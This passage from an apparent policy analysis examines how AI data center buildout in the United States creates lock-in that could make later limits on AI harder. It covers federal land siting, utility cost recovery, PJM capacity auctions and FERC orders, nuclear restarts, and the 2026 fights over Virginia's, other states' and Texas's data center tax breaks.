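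On September 1 David Gunter, an administrative judge in the Interior Department, ordered construction to stop while the appeals continue. He found that a solar farm and a data center were not "substantially the same", according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026). Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that the department's appeals board thought the environmental groups would probably show that the bureau had broken environmental law. The project still faced legal and environmental scrutiny in early December, according to KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

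### Does federal land bypass local opposition?

Critics say federal siting lets developers bypass towns that do not want them. In *Data Center Doug wants to "manufacture intelligence" on your public lands*, a post for a conservation advocacy group, Groetzinger (2026) argues that Burgum treats communities as an obstacle to override. Groetzinger also points to Virginia, where a company has proposed trading 73 acres of wetland for 36 acres of a national park unit so that it can build at least four data centers. Boulder City's experience supports the complaint, since city officials say they learned of the federal approval only after the bureau had granted it.

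Burgum responds that the benefits of data centers outweigh the challenges, and that his department's job is to find communities that agree. He has said that a national moratorium would mean surrendering to China, and has told the news site Breitbart that foreign "dark money" drives the opposition. That claim does little to explain the opposition in Boulder City, where dozens of residents protested and the planning commission voted almost unanimously against the project.

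The Energy Department makes a better case when it argues that data centers put damaged land back to use and bring jobs and tax revenue to places that lost their main industry. At Paducah, it has local utilities as partners, and Barr said local and state officials strongly supported the investment. Federal siting there seems to have relied on local support more than it bypassed opposition.

That difference also affects later restraint. Heatmap reported that Boulder City would lose an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes because the project moved to federal land. City officials say they would still have to pay for water and sewer connections. Boulder City therefore has little reason to defend the data center if a later government wants to limit it. Paducah would have much more reason to object, because it has been promised tax revenue and its local utilities would sell the power.

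The Nevada order shows that a federal approval can be suspended, at least on procedural grounds and before construction starts. Gunter accepted that data centers matter to the country, but found no proof that pausing this one would be a "major setback" for the national effort. Such a setback would be easier to prove for a finished campus ten times the size.

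## US power grids and nuclear restarts planned around AI demand

The power lines and plants that supply data centers, including those on federal land, often run for 40 years or more, outlasting several generations of chips. In much of the United States, ratepayers pay for this equipment gradually, so a data center that closes early can leave households paying for equipment built to serve it. An official who wanted to limit AI might then have to defend higher electricity bills for people who had nothing to do with the industry.

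Regulators spent much of 2026 trying to put more of this risk on data center companies. By December, some states had rules in force, but the main federal protections were still proposals.

### How a utility recovers its investment

A regulated utility usually has a local monopoly, and a state commission sets its prices. When the utility builds a substation, it asks the commission for permission to charge customers for it. The commission adds approved costs to the "rate base", the investment that customers have yet to pay off. Each year customers repay part of this investment and pay investors a return on the rest. Spreading repayment over decades keeps bills down and means that people pay for the equipment while they use it.

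The arrangement also makes customers bear the risk that the utility's plans fail. If a big user leaves, the unpaid balance stays in the rate base and the remaining customers cover it. A commission can make shareholders absorb the loss instead, but it will usually let a utility recover spending that looked prudent at the time. In 2017, two South Carolina utilities abandoned two half-built reactors at the V.C. Summer plant after spending about $9 billion, and their customers kept paying for the reactors.

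Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for one data center and recovers the money evenly over 40 years, or $25 million a year. The data center signs a 12-year contract but closes after five years. By then it has paid $125 million, and $875 million remains. The seven years left on the contract cover at most $175 million of that. Only the utility's customers in general were ever committed to paying the other $700 million.

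Different contract terms change the result:

| Terms when the data center closes after year 5 | Data center still pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $0 | $875 million |
| 12-year contract, paid in full | $175 million | $700 million |
| 12-year contract with an 85 percent minimum payment | $149 million | $726 million |
| Exit fee of three years' minimum payments | $64 million | $811 million |
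| Bankruptcy, with collateral worth one year's minimum payments | $21 million | $854 million |
| Whole cost recovered within the 12-year contract, paid in full | $583 million | $0 |

These figures leave out the return to investors, which at 8 percent would add $70 million in the sixth year alone. They also hold only if nobody else uses the equipment.

An exit fee can leave other customers worse off than holding the data center to its contract if the fee is smaller than the payments it replaces. Collateral matters most when the data center's owner has no money left. The gap between a 12-year contract and a 40-year recovery period makes the biggest difference. Closing it would raise the data center's payments from $25 million to $83 million a year, and a state that insisted on this might lose the project to a neighboring state.

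In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved one of the best-known large-load tariffs, which set special electricity terms for very big users. It applies to AEP Ohio, which delivers power to the data center cluster around Columbus. A new data center of more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it requested, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up of up to four years. The owner must show that it can afford this, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels the project or fails to meet its obligations.

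AEP Ohio's terms would protect other customers well against a data center that opens late or never fills up, but less well against one that closes in its fifteenth year. Many commercial contracts also excuse a party when events outside its control, sometimes including changes in the law, make it impossible to perform. If a government limit on AI allowed a data center to use such a clause to escape its minimum payments, other customers would lose this protection. A tariff can prevent this by requiring the payments whatever the reason for closing.

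A training cap would cause these losses only if it led the campus to close or use much less electricity, and a campus that switched to inference might do neither.

### What data centers have done to prices in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the largest power grid in the United States, serving more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centers. In many of these states, competing companies own the power plants, so investors rather than ratepayers take much of the risk of building them.

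PJM holds capacity auctions to make sure it will have enough power plants. Owners bid for a yearly payment in return for promising that their plants will be available, and customers fund these payments through their bills. At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant credited with 1,000 megawatts earns about $119 million a year before it sells any electricity.

| Delivery year, June to May | Capacity price per megawatt-day |
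|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

PJM's capacity price for 2024/25 was about $29. The last three prices all hit a cap, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. The cap resulted from a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro (S&P Global, 2025). Capped prices understate how scarce power has become. A simulation without the cap put the latest price at $554.72, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investor newsletter by Gayed (2026).

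PJM's July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid operator needs to meet its reliability standard (PJM, 2026). Utility Dive reported that the auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources, including 208 from upgrades to existing plants.

PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $6.3 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers (Egan, 2026, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*). That is 38 percent, or roughly $94 for every person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. The estimate depends on what the auction would have cost without data centers, which nobody can observe. But it is hard to dispute that data centers raised the cost. PJM (2025) increased its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 megawatts between two auctions, and nearly 5,100 of that came from data centers.

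If a limit on AI reduced demand for electricity, capacity prices would probably fall, and most households in PJM would gain while the plants' owners would lose. The gain would be delayed because PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029. Ratepayers could still have to pay for transmission lines, which remain a regulated investment even where power plants compete.

### The federal orders of June 2026

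The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. States regulate retail service, the sale of power to its users. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting data centers and other large users. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with orders giving each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction 60 days to justify its existing rules or explain how it would change them.

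FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, covers new users of at least 50 megawatts that do not share a site with a power plant. It notes that a state tariff like Ohio's can protect the customers of the utility that serves a data center, but may do nothing for customers of other utilities in the region, which may share the cost of the transmission lines.

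Buckeye, an Ohio power supplier, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in one zone, driven mostly by data centers, had led to around $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. The Kansas utility commission has its own minimum payment rule, but warned that it could not protect residents if a regional grid expanded for data centers that never arrived.

Under FERC's preliminary approach, whoever buys transmission service for a data center, often its utility, would sign a cost recovery agreement that guarantees a minimum contribution based on the megawatts requested, and would put up collateral. The payments would still be due if the data center opened at half size or not at all. FERC also wants PJM to publish which grid upgrades large users require and what those upgrades cost, because even state regulators have trouble getting this information.

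The order would apply mainly to future deals. FERC wrote that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, and asked for time to finish agreements already close to completion. That is fair to companies that have signed contracts, but it means that the campuses most likely to be running when a government considers restraint may be the ones whose deals protect other customers least.

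The June orders did not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would write the solutions itself if the grid operators failed to, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). Ratepayer advocates from five states thought the PJM order was too weak because it did not address how PJM divides the cost of upgrades among customers, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). FERC had said that it was not questioning the existing methods for dividing regional costs.

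### PJM's attempt to put data centers last in line

PJM's own plan for the shortage was called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. From June 2027, a new data center of at least 50 megawatts that did not bring its own new power supply would be among the first users to lose power in an emergency. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presented this as a way to connect data centers quickly without putting existing customers at risk of outages.

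According to Gayed, PJM would have stopped buying capacity for the data centers in this group, starting with the 2029/30 auction. This part of the plan is less visible but matters more for later restraint. Other customers would have had no reason to pay for power plants on the data centers' behalf, so the data centers could have closed without leaving those costs to other customers.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large electricity users. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Many of the rules would have applied directly to retail customers, who are the states' responsibility. FERC kept the plan's 50-megawatt definition of a large user and a registry of such users. In March, it had also declined the market monitor's request to confirm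 that PJM may refuse large users it cannot reliably serve, RTO Insider reported.

The one serious attempt to reduce how much PJM builds for data centers failed over who had the authority to do it. States could still write similar rules for their own retail customers, but a state that acted alone would risk driving data centers to neighboring states while still paying part of the region's costs.

PJM also proposed a "backstop", a one-time auction to buy power from new plants on longer contracts than usual. It would allow an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day, well above the regular cap. FERC accepted the core design in late September but suspended the auction until February 28, 2027, while it considers who should pay. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026). The backstop could create more lock-in than any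 of PJM's other plans, because customers could have to keep paying for plants long after the demand that justified them had gone.

The grid operators filed their proposals for connecting large users on November 16. PJM asked to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review, as Howland describes in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators concentrated on clearer cost information, flexible users, and data centers that bring their own power. Studying a plant and a data center together could reduce the power lines they need, leaving less to pay for if the data center closed.

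### A pledge to pay

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to build, bring or buy the power their new data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates and to pay whether or not they use the power.

That last promise addresses the central problem because it would hold even if a data center closed. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it, and a household whose bill went up could not sue to enforce it. It becomes binding only when a company signs a contract with a utility, and then the contract's length and collateral matter more than the pledge. The pledge also doesn't cover companies that did not sign it, including many of the developers that build campuses for the seven signatories.

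The pledge has still influenced how officials describe policy. The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed FERC's June orders as a way to advance the pledge. The administration has promised voters that AI will not raise their bills, so it would find it awkward to let a utility charge them for an abandoned campus. That gives it a reason to demand strong contracts now, and perhaps also to keep the campuses open later.

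### How much of the demand is real?

Utilities build for the demand they expect, so an overestimate can leave equipment unused even if no government limits AI. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centers to account for 30 of those. AES Ohio, a utility in western Ohio, told FERC that it expected more than 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

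Some of these data centers may never be built. A developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project and build wherever it gets connected first, and each utility may count the project in its forecast. FERC's order raises the concern that requests may be speculative but does not say how many are.

Requests to AEP Ohio for data center power fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13 after a new tariff required developers to commit money. The drop shows that many developers were unwilling to pay for the power they had requested. It doesn't prove that more than half the requests had no real project behind them, because some of the missing projects were probably real and moved to cheaper places.

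Small fees are unlikely to have the same effect. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study of a large user. FERC found that the grid operator's deposits would discourage speculative requests. But $110,000 is trivial for a campus that could cost $30 billion, so it is unlikely to stop a developer from keeping a place in several queues.

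PJM's backstop auction was first meant to buy 6,800 megawatts. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, it might need to buy as little as 630, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). That would be a cut of about 91 percent, but it equals only about 4 percent of the total capacity PJM needs. A shortage is the difference between the capacity PJM needs and the capacity it has, both very large numbers, so a modest error in either can determine whether customers pay for several big power plants or hardly any.

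American forecasters have made bigger mistakes. In the early 1970s utilities expected demand to keep growing by about 7 percent a year. Growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis, and utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors, some after spending billions. In 1999 two analysts, Peter Huber and Mark Mills, wrote in Forbes that the digital economy could use half the country's electricity within a decade. Data centers used about 2 percent in 2010, and more efficient equipment then kept their consumption nearly flat for years.

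AI companies could repeat that gain in efficiency, but there is more evidence for the present boom than there was for the 1999 prediction. The companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and PJM's shortage shows up in auction results as well as forecasts. The safest conclusion is that demand will rise a lot, by an amount nobody can predict to within several gigawatts.

### Three reactors brought back from retirement

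Nuclear power is the clearest example of how a federal loan and an AI company's contract can support the same equipment. Owners have decided to restart three American reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022.

| Plant | Owner | Capacity | Federal loan support | Buyer | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | Holtec | 800 MW | Up to $1.52 billion | Wolverine and Hoosier, two rural power cooperatives | Long-term |
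| Crane (Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | Constellation | 835 MW | $1 billion | Microsoft | 20 years |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | NextEra | 615 MW | None when the deal was announced | Google, with a local cooperative taking the rest | 25 years |

Of the nuclear restarts, Palisades depends most on public money and least on AI demand. The Energy Department guaranteed its loan in September 2024, Michigan contributed $300 million, and the Agriculture Department offered the two cooperatives buying its power more than $1.3 billion to make that power affordable. Federal regulators returned the plant to operational status in August 2025, but Holtec missed its goal of restarting it by the end of that year. The cooperatives serve homes, farms and businesses, so a limit on AI would barely affect their need for the power. The federal loan therefore gives Washington little reason to avoid such a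 limit.

Crane is the reactor next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. Constellation announced its restart in September 2024, when Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years. The federal loan followed 14 months later, with the restart planned for 2027. Constellation had already committed to the project, so the loan probably lowered its cost but did not prompt it. The reactor will feed the regional grid, and Microsoft will count the output against its data centers' electricity use. If a government closed one of those data centers, Microsoft would still want the power for others or could try to resell it.

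A collapse of the whole industry would be more serious for Crane. Power prices would fall, and Microsoft might try to renegotiate. But Microsoft earns most of its money from products that predate the AI boom, and Constellation owns the country's largest fleet of reactors. The Treasury's $1 billion is therefore much safer with Constellation than with a young AI developer.

Private contracts alone can support a nuclear restart, as at Duane Arnold. NextEra and Google announced their 25-year agreement in October 2025, with the restart planned for early 2029. In October 2026, Google also agreed to buy 890 megawatts of additional output from 11 Constellation reactors for 20 years, according to Gayed. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the upgrades. These contracts would outlast AEP Ohio's minimum payments by 8 to 13 years, and ratepayers do not guarantee them.

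### Would other customers use the power?

Defenders of the buildout reply that the new plants and lines will still be useful if AI demand falls, because electricity has many other uses, such as heating homes. A data center's chips have a much narrower range of buyers. New plants could also let the country close old coal plants that the Energy Department keeps ordering to stay open.

The US gas plant boom around 2000 partly supports the argument. Companies built plants quickly, and when power prices fell, owners such as Mirant and Calpine went bankrupt. Their creditors and new owners kept most of the plants running for years. The original investors lost heavily, but the public got a newer fleet of plants. The outcome depends heavily on who owns the plants, though. If regulated utilities had built them, their customers could have kept paying the original price.

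Most of PJM's power shortage comes from data centers, so if their demand disappeared, much of the need for new plants would too. Data centers account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of demand growth expected by 2030, and all other customers together account for only 2. At that pace, the other customers would take 90 years to add 30 gigawatts of demand. Electric cars and new factories could shorten that time, and utilities may never build that much capacity, but a general appeal to future demand does not justify the whole buildout.

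Location also affects whether power infrastructure built for AI can serve other customers. A reactor or gas plant on the regional grid can sell to anyone, as NextEra's plant at Paducah could, but a substation at a data center campus, or a line that ends there, has few other uses. Several of OpenAI's Stargate sites rely on their own gas plants, and a plant with no grid connection could not serve anyone else until someone built one.

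A partial limit on AI would be easier for the grid to absorb. If demand grew more slowly than planned, utilities could delay the next plant until demand caught up with the capacity they had already built. Delaying is much cheaper before they sign construction contracts, and PJM's shrinking backstop auction suggests that they sometimes will.

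## Virginia's data center tax exemption and the 2026 attempt to end it

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and since 2010 it has let most of them buy their computers without paying sales tax. The exemption saved companies about $1.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. In 2026 the state Senate tried to end it eight years early, which delayed the state budget until the last days of June. The exemption remains, but data centers now pay a new tax on their electricity.

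### What the exemption covers and costs

Buyers in Virginia ordinarily pay a sales tax of 5.3 percent, or 6 percent in the north of the state. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), the data center exemption covers servers, routers, chillers and backup generators. It does not cover the building, but it does apply to replacement equipment, which is important because operators typically replace their computers about every five years.

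To qualify, an operator signs a memorandum of understanding with the state's economic development agency and commits to a minimum investment and number of jobs, usually $150 million and 50 jobs. The exemption expires in 2035, but a 2023 law lets an operator keep it until 2040 by investing $35 billion and creating 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 by investing $100 billion and creating 2,500. Only the largest companies can meet those targets, and 2050 is 20 years after the current governor's term ends.

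The cost has grown far beyond what lawmakers expected:

| Fiscal year | State and local revenue forgone |
|---|---|
| Original yearly estimate | $2.1 million |
| 2021, as forecast in 2016 | $56.6 million |
| 2023 | $928 million |
| 2024 | $1.29 billion |
| 2025 | $1.94 billion |

The two early estimates come from The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), an analysis by a policy group that wants the exemption repealed, and the 2023 figure comes from WYDaily (2025). Some of the increase comes from better counting. According to *Economic Development Incentives 2024*, a state audit report, officials had put the cost at $80 million to $100 million a year until new reporting rules raised the estimates to between $412 million and $685 million for the state's share alone. The first full report under those rules appeared in January 2024, after lawmakers had offered to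 extend the exemption to 2050.

Only 56 companies claimed the exemption in 2025, and The Commonwealth Institute reports that five companies received 82 percent of the savings in 2023.

### How the auditors arrived at 22 cents

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) evaluates state programs for Virginia's legislature. In November 2026, its staff reported that the exemption had cost more than $4.05 billion over five years (Scott, 2026, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*). That was 60 percent of all the state business incentives the commission counted over a decade.

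Over the five years to fiscal 2025, the exemption was worth about $811.5 million a year to data centers, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The commission's staff estimated that the investment the exemption drew to Virginia brought the state $179.4 million a year in taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar of the tax break.

An earlier commission analysis had put the return at 48 cents, according to a newsletter by Ashley. The number of jobs per $1 million forgone has fallen too, from 84 in the commission's 2024 study, quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, to 29 in the new report. Changes in method may explain part of the drop, but the tax savings also rose 50 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while employment at the participating data centers rose 18 percent, to 9,395 people.

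The tax department's report makes the exemption look profitable, comparing $3.2 billion in tax savings over two years with $5.3 billion in state and local revenue, or about $1.65 for each dollar forgone. The main difference is that the department includes local taxes, which make up two-thirds of its revenue estimate. It also compares each year's savings with five years of revenue and includes jobs that already existed, so it may count some revenue twice. The companies supplied the data, and nobody checked it independently.

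Neither calculation shows how much Virginia would have collected if the exemption had never existed. A data center that went to Ohio instead would have paid Virginia no sales tax. The commission has usually assumed that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere. If the new report uses that assumption, then without the exemption Virginia would have collected about $81 million a year in sales tax but lost the $179 million in other taxes, leaving the state treasury nearly $100 million a year worse off.

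An evaluation for the State of Georgia assumed instead that 70 percent of data center activity there would have happened anyway. Under that assumption, Virginia gave up about $568 million a year in sales tax it could have collected to attract about $60 million in other taxes. As a rough estimate, the exemption pays for itself at the state level only if it determined the location of at least 80 percent of the investment.

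That seems doubtful today. The exemption reduces the total cost of an average Virginia project by about 4 percent. In 2019, when the commission made its 90 percent estimate, a company choosing between two similar sites could easily have based its decision on a saving of that size. Electricity has since become so scarce that a company with a grid connection in Virginia would probably hesitate to give it up to save 4 percent.

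The assumption is even less plausible for existing data centers. Their owners would have to abandon a building and its power supply to avoid the tax, so ending the exemption early would probably raise far more from them than from companies still choosing a site. This is an example of the obsolescing bargain, which also explains why companies want a written promise before they build.

### The state pays and the counties collect

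Virginia's cities and counties tax data center land, buildings and computers. Loudoun County, west of Washington, expects nearly $1.3 billion from its tax on data center equipment in the budget year ending in June 2027. The Commonwealth Institute puts that revenue at 40 percent of the county's general fund. Neighboring Prince William County expects $334 million from its tax on business property, which includes data center computers.

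If a company buys $100 million of servers for a site in Loudoun County, the exemption saves it the 6 percent sales tax, or $6 million, most of which would have gone to the state. The county taxes computers at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. It assesses them at 50 percent of the purchase price in the first year, falling by steps to 10 percent in the fifth. Over those five years it collects about $6.2 million, roughly as much as the state and its localities together give up in sales tax.

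Loudoun's revenue depends on companies continuing to buy new equipment, because a server brings in only a fifth as much tax in its fifth year as in its first. If a limit on AI, such as a training cap, made operators less eager to buy the newest chips, the county would lose revenue within a year or two, even if every data center stayed open. The loss might be moderate, since many of the data centers serve ordinary cloud customers, but even a moderate loss would matter because the industry provides 40 percent of the county's general fund.

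The county has already experienced this on a small scale. In 2021 it collected about $60 million less from data centers than it had forecast. In March 2025 its supervisors ended the automatic right to build data centers in areas zoned for them, so each new proposal now needs a public hearing and a vote. The change limits the county's dependence on new data centers, but not on existing ones. That dependence could grow even without new construction, as operators replace old servers with more expensive AI chips.

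Opponents reply that the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in (Sowers 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). That is true for Virginia as a whole if the exemption attracted little of the investment. But this gives Loudoun no reason to want a change, because taxpayers elsewhere in the state pay most of the cost.

### The budget fight

Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature and the governorship in 2026, so the fight over the exemption was largely within one party. The Senate's budget proposal ended the exemption in 2027. Senate budget writers expected this to raise more than $1.9 billion for state and local governments over two years, and planned to spend the state's share on public employees' pay, health care and childcare. Louise Lucas, the Senate's president pro tempore and finance committee chair, led the effort to end the exemption.

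The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption until 2035 but require data centers to meet stricter clean energy standards. Its budget assumed no new revenue from the change. This made compromise difficult, because the Senate had already assigned the revenue from ending the exemption to programs that the House had no way to pay for.

Governor Abigail Spanberger sided with the House. She and House Democrats argued that repeal would amount to breaking a contract and could harm Virginia's business climate, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026). By mid-June this argument had become central, according to *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* (Khalil, 2026). Lucas was unmoved and told Spanberger that week, "Governor, read the damn room," according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside the fight over Virginia's data centers*.

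Lucas had a point about the political mood. The share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent by 2026. By then, senators from both parties had called for a pause on new development.

Without a budget by July 1, Virginia would have faced its first government shutdown. Lucas's group held out until the final week, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. House and Senate leaders reached a deal on June 19, and the legislature passed it on June 22. Kutner (2026) reported the reactions that day in *Legislators, advocates on Virginia's new data center tax and regulation scheme*.

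The deal kept the sales tax exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on electricity that data centers use. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as the country's first statewide tax of this kind. The tax lasts two years. The state can keep at most $600 million a year from it and must return any excess to the data centers. The deal also provides for enforceable noise standards and rules on water cooling, and orders a legislative study of data center taxes before the 2027 session.

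The new electricity tax recovers a little under a third of what companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. At $1.94 billion a year, keeping the exemption from mid-2026 until 2035 would cost about $17.5 billion. The tax would recover at most $1.2 billion of that unless lawmakers renew it.

### Why the exemption survived

The exemption survived even though the Senate had a ready use for the money repeal would have raised and voters had turned against the industry. A need to protect public money cannot explain its survival, because Virginia had made no loans that repeal could have endangered, and repeal would have increased state revenue.

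The promise to companies seems to have mattered most. Each company had signed a memorandum with a state agency and could say that it had planned its investments around the 2035 date. A company might not have won in court, because American judges usually want very plain language before treating a tax law as a contract that binds later legislatures, and nobody tested Virginia's memorandums. The fear of being seen to break a deal still influenced the governor and the House.

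Spanberger was also concerned about the state's reputation, and whether the next company considering Virginia would believe what the state told it. She had not staked her own name on a particular campus, so her position differed from Trump's after he endorsed Stargate. The state's reputation was a reasonable exit cost to weigh, since a state known for canceling incentives may have to offer bigger ones. But it's hard to say how large that cost would have been. Companies had been getting a benefit worth 900 times the original yearly estimate, and many might have understood why a legislature would reconsider.

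Concern about local revenue was probably a secondary influence. Repeal would not have directly affected the counties' property taxes, but it could have reduced the revenue from them if companies bought fewer servers in Virginia. The governor and House leaders did not make this their main argument, so there is little evidence that it decided the outcome.

Some lawmakers may have thought the exemption was good policy and would have opposed repeal even if Virginia had promised nothing. Cardinal News (2026) pointed out during the fight that the exemption ranked second among Virginia's incentives in one of the commission's comparisons. The episode is therefore good evidence that promises make support harder to withdraw, but it can't show that the exemption would have ended without them.

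The electricity tax also shows how narrow Virginia's promise was. The state had promised only to exempt computers from sales tax, so lawmakers who felt unable to break that commitment were still willing to take $600 million a year from the industry through a different tax. A limit on training would also fall outside the promise, because a memorandum about sales tax gives no company permission to train a model. Companies would still complain that the state had changed the terms after they had built their data centers.

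The settlement gave the state a new financial interest in the industry, because it now earns money when data centers use electricity. The tax's $600 million cap limits that interest. Revenue reaches the cap once data centers use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. If demand were above that level and a limit on AI reduced it, the state would lose no revenue from the tax until demand fell below that level.

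### Exemptions in other states

Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies and is generally critical of them, counted 32 states that exempt data center equipment from sales tax, according to Ashley's summary. Of the 20 states that disclose the cost, ten lose more than $100 million a year. Cobler and Mahajan (2026) found in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that Texas, where the governor has proposed ending the exemption, is giving up more than $1 billion a year. Good Jobs First also found that states that had calculated their returns lost between 52 and 70 cents per dollar. Virginia's new figure implies a loss of 78 cents, more than any of them.

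Defenders dispute both the size of the benefit and the starting point. They can cite the 2024 study in which JLARC itself credited the industry with 74,000 jobs in the state. That total is nearly eight times the number of people the participating companies employ at their data centers, because it includes construction and supplier jobs. The jobs are real, but many of those in construction last only as long as the state keeps adding data centers. The companies also invested about $80 billion in Virginia in fiscal 2024 and 2025.

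The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling the exemptions subsidies. It argues that a server is production equipment, like a machine tool, and that 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. On this view, the 22-cent figure measures a return on money the state should never have expected to collect. Economists generally dislike taxing what businesses use to make other things, since the tax is hidden in the final price. But Virginia's exemption is available only to companies that promise a large investment and new jobs, so it looks much more like a deal with particular companies than a general principle of taxation.

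Several states tried to withdraw their exemptions in 2026:

| State | Action | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027 | Exemption kept, electricity tax added |
| Pennsylvania | Both chambers passed repeal language | No repeal enacted |
| Ohio | Suspended the exemption for new applicants | Suspension in force |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement equipment | In force since July 1 |

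Pennsylvania came close to repealing its data center tax exemption. In June its House voted to revoke the exemption with support from both parties, and one supporter compared the building boom to a "gold rush" (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026). The Senate also passed repeal language, but no bill reached the governor (Direct Message News, *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031*, 2026). The July budget left the exemption in place (Huangpu, *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched*, 2026). Lawmakers instead required data centers to report their energy use and left out more aggressive measures (Aton, *Pennsylvania budget demands details on data centers*, 2026).

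In November, repeal was still a possibility in Pennsylvania, and 16 sites there held exemption certificates, according to *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026). Pennsylvania also has trouble estimating what it would gain from repeal, because in 2021 it stopped refunding the tax and began waiving it without tracking the amounts. As a result, the state doesn't know precisely how much each company saves.

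Ohio's approach of closing the exemption to new applicants avoids the argument about broken promises, because companies that already have the exemption keep it. However, the state saves no money on the data centers those companies have already built.

Washington State went further with a law, signed in the spring, that ended its exemption for operators replacing or refurbishing old servers (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). The governor's office expected the repeal to raise $60 million a year. This kind of repeal mainly affects existing data centers, whose owners can most easily say they relied on the state.

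Washington Governor Bob Ferguson has since proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centers, which would bring in more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. The legislature would have to agree. An earlier review by state auditors, *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026), estimated that data centers in three urban counties had saved $42.4 million since 2023. The data centers reported adding 53 family-wage jobs, which works out to about $800,000 in lost tax for each job.

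Washington had much less money at stake than Virginia, and no county there has Loudoun's concentration of data centers. But Washington's law shows that a legislature can withdraw support from data centers already running, and do it within a few months.

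## Texas in 2026: a pause on data center approvals, and its end

Texas has more data centers than any state except Virginia, and its governor, Greg Abbott, spent a decade helping to attract them. In the summer of 2026, with an election approaching, Abbott turned against a tax break he had signed and stopped the state from approving new projects. On November 3 he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had also promised a pause. His administration was issuing permits again by November 16.

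Abbott had little trouble changing course, even though he had publicly promoted the industry. But his pause applied only to data centers that still needed approval, and it lasted about as long as the campaign.

### From "epicenter" to moratorium

In 2015 Abbott signed a law that exempts large data centers from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The exemption is expected to cost the state $3.2 billion over two years (KTBB, 2026). In November 2025 Abbott stood beside Google executives as they announced a $40 billion investment, and he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development."

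Seven months later, on June 10, 2026, he told the state's electricity regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need. On June 30, at a campaign stop in the small town of Bullard, he called for banning AI data centers from rural neighborhoods and ending the tax break.

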